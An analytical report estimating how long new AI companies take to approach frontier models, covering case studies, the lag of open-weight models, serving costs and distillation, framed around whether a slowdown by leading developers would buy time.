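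| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion in 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 | none yet | |

"Near the frontier" here means that the model competed with the best public models on a broad range of tests when it came out. Often the only early evidence was the developer's own tests, so the date when a company reached this level is open to argument. For xAI, Grok 2 (August 2024) would also be a reasonable choice and would shorten the company's time to 17 months. Founding dates are uncertain too. Musk registered xAI in March 2023 but announced it in July, which Fortune (2024) gives as its founding month.

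Mistral was the quickest. Two of its three founders had just helped build Meta's Llama models and the third came from DeepMind, so they already knew how to train a language model. They raised €105 million within weeks. The leading models were also improving slowly at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost a year old when Mistral Large came second to it in Mistral's own tests. Mistral has since fallen further behind. In a November 2026 test of writing fast code for AI chips, Mistral Large 4 solved about 50 of 69 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

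Moonshot took four times as long. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the company's own tests but trailed Claude Fable 5. Three days after unveiling it, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Chips were probably its main constraint, since US export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022, before Moonshot existed. DeepSeek faced the same controls, but its parent company had bought its chips earlier.

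### xAI and the 122-day data centre

xAI started with a dozen founders from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and had a first model within months. It trained Grok 2 on only 8,000 chips, according to R&D World. To go further it needed a much larger cluster, and the cloud companies couldn't supply one as soon as Musk wanted it.

xAI took over a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and filled it with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Musk wrote that the work took 122 days. IT-Online reports that systems of that size usually take many months to years. Lockwood cites Nvidia as saying that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. xAI then doubled the cluster, now called Colossus, to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

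At the sustained speed assumed earlier, the first 100,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reach 10²⁶ in a month. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. xAI released it in February 2025, less than ten months after work on the factory began. A company with a working team and enough money can evidently equip an empty building and produce a frontier model in under a year.

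xAI, though, had exceptional funding and other advantages that an ordinary start-up lacks. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and xAI raised some $12 billion in 2024. The site drew an estimated 250 megawatts, more than the local grid could deliver at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines and used Tesla batteries to smooth the supply. Musk also had Nvidia send his other companies chips that had been reserved for Tesla, and his social network X supplied data and customers.

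### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. By 2021 High-Flyer had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so when Liang set up DeepSeek in July 2023, the new company started with computing power, engineers who could run it, and an owner who did not need quick revenue. The 18 months in the table do not include that preparation.

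DeepSeek used its chips unusually well. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and compressed the data the model stores about earlier text. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual approximation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model.

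The technical report for V3 includes a cost table that soon became famous:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The total is the rental value of the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek says in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. Part of V3's post-training data came from an earlier reasoning model, and the cost of training that model is excluded too. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $60 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each. A newcomer that could not rent chips would therefore need about ten times the published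 total before starting.

DeepSeek would have spent $22 million to $56 million on compute to produce V3 if all its research compute cost four to ten times as much as the final run, as at the developers Denain and Wu examined. The true figure could be higher because V3 was not its first model. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek did not confirm that estimate, which covers far more than one model. But a company that wanted to copy DeepSeek's position would need to spend closer to that amount than to the $5.6 million cost of V3's final run.

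DeepSeek used efficient methods to get near the frontier with modest computing power, but it needed that computing power from the start to develop the methods. Later entrants have an easier time because DeepSeek published its designs.

### Thinking Machines and experienced staff

Mira Murati left OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer, in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines the following February. The company hired many of her former colleagues, and its advisers include Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. It raised $2 billion in its first round, according to a short DoNews item, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. If experience and money were enough to build a model quickly, the company should have had one within months.

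Thinking Machines Lab took 17 months to build Inkling. Its *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of which are used for each token. The model was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company says Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. In Raschka's comparison with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, Inkling was about 6 points ahead on a test of factual recall but 19 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

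Most of the 17 months probably went on hiring, building training software, preparing data and running experiments. Money for pretraining did not hold the company back. The published figures imply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost around $22 million at November's rental price for an H100, or about 1% of the first funding round. That estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which involved more than 30 million attempts at tasks. In October 2025 the company launched Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune other developers' open-weight models on its machines. Tinker brought in users and gave the staff practice at running large training jobs before their own model was ready.

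The company also built on other developers' work. Inkling's mixture-of-experts layers follow the design of DeepSeek-V3, according to weijinresearch's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*. Its post-training began with examples generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The second model came less than four months after the first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced it on 5 November. In the company's own tests, it beat Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, by 72.1% to 68.5%, though it lost to K3 on some others. A company 21 months old therefore had a model roughly level, at least in coding, with one that had come close to the best American models in July. The new model was still well behind November's frontier, solving 54 of the 69 chip-code tasks while GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

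Former staff of existing laboratories founded most of the serious newcomers, including Anthropic, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines. DeepSeek is the main exception. Employers in California generally can't stop engineers from joining or founding a competitor, so one resignation can create a new company with years of experience. But start-ups can also lose staff back to established companies. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, and Andrew Tulloch had already gone to Meta, according to the *Thinking Machines Lab* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

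Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reports that by September Thinking Machines Lab was in talks for another $5 billion to $6 billion. The information came from one investor briefing its own backers. Very few start-ups have a chipmaker's support, which is especially useful during a chip shortage.

### A late change of course at Reflection

Reflection also has Nvidia's backing. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024 and first built coding agents. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion and turned to training open models. The company released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on 16 October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*), a year after that change and 31 months after the founding.

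*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 by then. According to the same article, Reflection signed two contracts for computing power, one for $6.3 billion with SpaceX in June and one for $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius in July. Because it signed them only a few months before releasing Beam, its next model will be a better test of what that much capacity can do. SpaceX also owns a frontier developer, so it is renting chips to a company that might overtake its own. Laskin compared his models to rocket ships and said that "to build a big rocket ship, it takes time" (Olson, 2026, *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race*).

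### What Arcee did with $20 million

Arcee had spent two years adapting other people's open models for business customers, work that needed only 64 H100s. In July 2025 it released a small, 4.5-billion-parameter model of its own and decided to train one almost a hundred times larger. Its staff knew this would take about six months, so they aimed to match a model that was already out, Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

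Arcee spent about two months choosing a design. Meanwhile, it looked for chips, which its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects took "quite a while" because the company had never signed a large contract. It first trained two smaller models on 512 chips, one for a little over 30 days and the other for about 45, to find problems before training the larger model. To save time, it relied on methods that others had already used at scale. For example, it adopted Muon, a newer way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, partly because Moonshot had used it for Kimi.

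Arcee also had help from other companies. Its partner DatologyAI prepared much of the data, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits several engineers who work for another start-up, Prime Intellect. The first attempts to train the large model were unstable because the part that assigns tokens to sub-networks kept sending too many to some of them, so the team had to devise a new way to balance the load.

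The final run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. VentureBeat attributes the whole $20 million to that run, but Arcee says it also covered the other three models and salaries. The $20 million was around two-fifths of all the money the company had raised. Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 40% of what V3 required.

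Arcee would find the same training run harder to afford now. The run used about 1.6 million chip-hours, and at the late November price of $10.85 an hour for a B300, the rent alone would be $17.6 million. A long contract would cost less per hour, if Arcee could get one.

A version of Trinity Large that was still in training scored 82 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 75 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's R1, which was near the frontier when it was released, had scored 84 and 71.5 about a year earlier. A 30-person company had therefore roughly matched R1's results on these two tests a year later. That is impressive for the money, though by 2026 both tests were old enough that developers could have trained their models with them in mind.

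### Companies that fell short

Entry looks quicker and more reliable than it is because successful companies are easier to remember. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and in March 2024 released a model that came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Adept, founded the same year, raised over $400 million but never released a general model near the frontier, and Amazon hired its founders in June 2024. The Chinese company 01.AI, founded in March 2023, released a well-regarded model eight months later but gave up training the largest models in early 2025.

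Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $3 billion in its first ten months without releasing anything. It did not intend to sell a product before it had built a safe superintelligence, so the lack of a release is weak evidence about its progress. Release dates can therefore be a poor measure of what a secretive company has achieved.

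Excluding Safe Superintelligence, this makes nine well-funded companies founded since 2022, including six from the table. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Inflection) came near the frontier within about two years, and Moonshot did so later. The sample is small, and a stricter definition of "near" would exclude Mistral and Inflection from the successes. Other failures surely attracted less attention, so the true success rate is probably lower than five in nine.

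Epoch AI's counts also suggest that few developers train models with close to the most compute. The number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run has grown by only about 11% a year since 2010, with a historical median of three models a year. The number above any fixed level of compute grows much faster. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A new company can therefore reach a level of compute that was once the frontier and still be far behind the leading developers.

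### Whether entry has become faster

New companies now take longer to release a first model. The four companies from 2023 that trained their own models from the start took four to eight months, while Thinking Machines took 17 months and Reflection took 12, even counting only from when it changed course. This is partly because a respectable first model is now much larger. In November 2023, DeepSeek released a general model with 67 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Inkling used about 14 times as much computation as that model. A company with billions of dollars would also gain little by releasing a small model first.

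Arcee's results suggest that reaching a fixed level of capability has become faster and cheaper. Newcomers can copy published designs, start post-training with examples from open models, and hire people who have done the work before. Very few people had that experience in early 2023.

AI-written code should help small teams most, since they have the fewest specialists. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level chip code for V3 by hand, which few people could do at the time. In a test of 69 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 within ten hours, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 55. Thinking Machines had the model Inkling write a fine-tuning job for itself, run it and check the result, although the goal was only to make it stop using the letter "e". Models are less reliable at post-training models on their own. On PostTrainBench, which measures that ability, the best of four open models in Thinking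 Machines' comparison scored 36.8%.

No company has published a comparison of how long it takes to train a model with and without help from AI. Even if AI saved a lot of engineering time, companies would still have to wait for chips and complete the training run. If AI had halved the time Arcee spent on everything except its 33-day run, Arcee would have taken about three and a half months instead of six. Help from AI may partly explain why the second Inkling came quickly, but a company that already has its data, software and cluster should be faster the second time anyway.

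### How long the next company would take

A company that starts in late 2026 with at least $1 billion and experienced staff would probably need 12 to 18 months to release a strong model of its own. It would need about 18 months to three years to come near the frontier, and it has at best an even chance of getting there. Mistral's ten months is a poor precedent because frontier models have since become far more expensive to build and now improve faster. The 18-month figure is close to DeepSeek's time. Moonshot's 40 months is longer than the range because export controls slowed it, and an American company that could not get chips might take just as long.

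A small company with $20 million to $50 million could train a model about a year behind the frontier in six to twelve months if it already has a team with post-training experience and can get a couple of thousand chips. A company starting from nothing would realistically need two years or more, since Arcee took about two and a half. None of the small companies covered here has come near the frontier by training from scratch. A company that builds on open weights can release a product much sooner.

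Given these ranges, a company founded on the day a six-month slowdown began would almost certainly be too late to undo it. Companies that already have staff, chips and a first model, such as Thinking Machines and Reflection, are a more immediate concern.

Reflection's next model is the most useful case to watch. If it comes near the frontier by mid-2027, a year of access to a very large cluster may be enough for a company that was well behind to catch up, and the upper end of the range for well-funded companies should fall. If a company founded in 2026 came near the frontier within a year, that would show the lower end is also too high. The estimate for small companies should fall if a team of ten repeats Arcee's work for a few million dollars, with AI doing most of the engineering. Both estimates should rise if chips stay scarce through 2027 or if investors lose interest before the new companies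 have much revenue.

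## What open-weight models give a newcomer

Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 Pro for free. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, which would cost about $20 million at November's rental price for an H100. If research takes four to ten times as much compute as the final run, as it did at the developers Denain and Wu examined, a company that downloads the model avoids spending $80 million to $200 million. It also skips a long training run and doesn't need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one job.

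A company that builds on an open-weight model still starts some months behind the frontier. Estimates of that lag range from 64 days to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, most of them based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first public closed model to reach the same score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests, some of them unpublished. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills.

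| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | 8 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
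| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, on the day its weights came out | 175 days |

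Epoch AI's method favors open models. For each day, its researchers take the best open model so far and find the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, they recalculate the index many times from resampled results and count the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the estimated gap would be six months instead of four.

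The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The average gap in index points rose from about 7 to 8, and the 90% interval around the later figure runs from 7 to 11. The later average also covers only five months, compared with almost three years for the earlier one.

Raschka gets shorter lags for the Kimi models partly because he measures on release day, when an open model is closest to the frontier. After that, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its predecessor, K3, was released about 100 days before K3.1 Pro and was 95 days behind at the time. If no better open model had come out between the two releases, the lag would have averaged about 145 days over that period, rising to about 195 before dropping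 to 64. A start-up that needs a model on an ordinary day should expect a lag closer to that average.

### Public tests and private ones

The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models in April. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, and scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

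CAISI combines such results with a formula borrowed from school testing. A model of capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI scores capability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds on any given task. Where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A customer would notice that difference, even though the delay is only eight months.

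The comparison of 17 benchmarks also supports this, since the open models' lag on private tests is nearly twice that on public ones. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public questions, and developers of open models seem to do this more. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on tests they selected, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work at SemiAnalysis. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

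Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosts that promise to store nothing, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

Hacking tests show the same contrast. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark. On Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171 by October. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on simulated attacks that require long planning, though AISI has fewer tests of simulated attacks.

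Epoch AI's figure of four months is a reasonable first guide for a start-up that wants to build an ordinary coding or office product, though a trial on its own customers' tasks would be better. The hacking figures are more useful for judging how long defenders have before a skill spreads. I would not rely on a public benchmark to judge whether restraint by the leading companies gains time, because unfamiliar problems matter most for that question. The figure of eight to ten months on private tests is more relevant.

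### What a lag in months leaves out

All these figures give the age of the closed model that open models now match, which may differ from the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. On the index Raschka used, K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Fable 5.2, which came out within a week of K3.1 Pro's weights, scored 368. Ergo scored 323, so the 14 points between Ergo and K3.1 Pro correspond to 84 days of progress by closed models. At that pace, gaining the 31 points between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 would take about six months, twice the 93 days that Raschka measured. Open developers may well improve faster than that, but the lag Raschka measured is short partly because it reflects the moment just before the best closed models improved sharply.

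Closed developers also have models that nobody outside can test. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Fable, assuming the company finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. A slowdown in training would affect these private models first, so a newcomer's lag behind the work that the leaders are restraining is probably several months longer than any figure in the table.

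### From download to product

A start-up must first choose a model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3 with 3 trillion parameters. A small company might prefer Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, comes with an MIT licence. That licence allows almost any commercial use. Some customers refuse Chinese models, partly because outsiders cannot fully examine how the developers made them. A start-up serving those customers could use Amazon's Ergo, but it would start nearly three months further behind.

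The start-up then trains the model on its own tasks. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows how much this stage can add. K3 matched the closed frontier of late April and K3.1 Pro matched that of early September, so Moonshot covered about 130 days of frontier progress in about 100 days without pretraining a new model. Anyone with K3's weights could have tried the same, although few newcomers have Moonshot's staff, training tasks or knowledge of how it built K3.

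Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

Cursor and Thinking Machines have both trained Kimi K2.5 further, but start-ups seldom publish what such work costs. Arcee's earlier business of adapting open models ran on 64 H100s, which gives some idea of the cost. At November's price, renting those chips around the clock would cost about $136,000 a month, or $1.7 million a year. Salaries for a team of ten engineers would probably add more than the rent. Arcee later spent $20 million to train its own models, so a company that only adapts models can start with a small fraction of that.

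### What it costs to serve users

A model's size determines the minimum number of chips a company needs to run it. If each parameter takes half a byte, the 3 trillion parameters of K3.1 Pro fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 19 would have just enough memory to store the model, and a company would want at least 24 to leave room for users' text. Renting 24 H100s would cost about $51,000 a month. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s would also be enough and would cost about $62,000 a month. GLM-5.3 Flash would fit on four H100s, which would cost about $8,500 a month.

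A company pays this rent whether or not anyone uses the model. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so $62,000 a month would buy about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 1,600 every second, ignoring the charge for input. A start-up with less traffic would do better to pay by the token, either to the developer or to a hosting company such as Fireworks, which runs open models for others. Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume that OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March.

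A start-up that only wants cheap answers may save little by choosing an open-weight model over a small closed one. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has open weights, with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model with about the same overall capability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI calculated a much larger gap between V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, an expensive flagship. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. But smaller closed models have since reached a similar level to Opus 4.5. A start-up has a stronger reason to choose open weights if it needs to keep customers' data on its own machines, or wants a model that no supplier can change or withdraw.

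Small models that run on much cheaper hardware eventually become good enough to use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Serving costs may therefore stop being a serious obstacle after about a year for a product that doesn't need the latest capabilities.

The supply of chips still limits a popular service. Moonshot had to halt new subscriptions when demand for K3 exceeded what its chips could serve. A newcomer with the same weights would hit the same limit once it attracted enough users, and the large developers have already booked most of the chips. Hosting companies can supply capacity, but they also sell the same model to the newcomer's competitors.

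A company that builds on open weights can have a competent product within weeks, but so can hundreds of others, and customers will pay extra only for something the others lack, such as better training data or an established sales force. To surpass the leading models, it would also need much more computing power than adapting a model takes. Open weights therefore help a newcomer start an AI company much more than they help it threaten the leading ones.

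### What one open model did for $1,000

A model several months behind the frontier can still be powerful. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, Mozilla's browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes before all users have received them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits (attacks that use a flaw) against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in compute.

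Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preparation and early tests. They spent around $100,000 more on Google's Chrome without success. So a first attempt by someone else could cost a hundred times as much as each later one, or fail. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the attacks on the newest versions of Firefox relied on.

Still, $100,000 is less than a month's rent on Arcee's 64 chips. By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as closed models from the spring, so a six-month lag doesn't keep a small organisation from getting serious capabilities.

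### The companies that supply the weights

Newcomers can build on open-weight models only while somebody else pays for pretraining and releases the weights. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. These companies have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power shipped worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

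The chip shortage is also one reason these companies publish their weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that a release lets a model's developer use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants Kimi, but other companies can host it, which spreads the model and Moonshot's reputation. Moonshot still earns money from its own subscriptions and from developers who prefer to buy from it directly. Publishing makes sense for Moonshot as long as the reputation is worth more than the sales it loses to other hosts. A company with plenty of chips and paying customers might keep its weights private.

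Some developers of open-weight models already withhold the weights of some of their models. Meta helped make open weights popular with Llama in 2023, and its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. The same is true of two of Alibaba's stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, though Alibaba has published the weights of many others.

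Concern about misuse has produced smaller restrictions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, then released them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model. A two-week delay makes almost no difference to a start-up. Removing data could matter more if developers did the same for other skills, because a newcomer would have to restore the ones its product needed.

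Evidence from the last two months of 2026 suggests that companies will keep releasing open-weight models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot published the weights of its flagship model in November, less than two weeks after announcing the model. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Reflection and Thinking Machines now supply open-weight models too.

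American suppliers of open weights reduce the risk that a decision in Beijing could cut newcomers off from new models. On 3 December, a company limited to American weights would have been 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for one that could use Kimi, so losing every new Chinese model would have set it back about three months. The delay would grow afterwards if American developers published less once they no longer faced Chinese competition.

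If all suppliers stopped releasing open-weight models, newcomers would still have the weights they had already downloaded. They could improve these with further training for a while, but frontier models would keep improving too. A model three months behind the frontier today would be 15 months behind in a year if nobody improved it.

### Whether the lag is growing

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, that took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They say the time has halved with each era, but three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model they count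 as the first. If they counted GPT-5.2 as the first agent model, the time would be six months.

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Both results can be right, because an open model may match the first agent more quickly than earlier open models matched the first reasoner, while closed developers use the same months to get further ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one.

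Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 368 on the index Raschka used. The time an open model takes to reach that score will show whether open models are keeping pace. If one reaches it by mid-February 2027, its developer will have matched K3's lag of 95 days. If none has by early May, the lag will have passed 175 days, and open models will have fallen clearly further behind. Running CAISI's unpublished tests on an open model that reaches 368 would show whether it had also caught up on unfamiliar work.

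The suppliers' decisions may be an earlier signal. If Moonshot or DeepSeek kept the weights of its next flagship private, newcomers would fall behind even if Chinese developers as a whole kept pace with American ones. Their lag would shrink quickly if a frontier company published the weights of its best model, or if closed developers slowed down while open developers did not.

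## Whether followers would catch up if the leaders slowed down

A developer three or four months behind the frontier would not necessarily reach it three or four months after the leaders stopped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 uses "forward-looking gap" for the time the developer would actually need. This gap has to be forecast, and it depends on the follower's chips and staff, how much AI speeds up its research, and how much of its past progress came from the leaders.

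### What followers take from the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The developer can copy the leaders' methods, train on their models' outputs, or invent better methods before they do, which is the only one of the three that can put it ahead of them.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google also developed many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models. Still, a developer short of chips has a strong reason to find efficient methods. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives the example of Mooncake, software that Moonshot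 built because it had too few chips.

Copying a method is easier than inventing one, because papers, former staff and releases reveal parts of how it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took. Normally a follower that copies a method falls behind again during its own training run, which may take three months, but it would fall behind much less if the leaders slowed down.

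### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher gives to each possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all of these probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that developers now train on the teacher's answers instead, after throwing out the poor ones.

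A Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes a small case from 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that the result of one expensive query can be reused.

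The reasoning a model writes out before its answer is especially useful for training other models. OpenAI hides this reasoning by default and Google began hiding Gemini's, so developers who want it have to get around the restriction.

Some skills transfer much better than others. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models that learned from its outputs:

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
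|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25%. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it.

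Distillation also helps less with reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another model's attempts are no substitute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning. Answers from another model mostly provide a starting point for it. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without that starting point, although the training was less efficient and the result was slightly odd.

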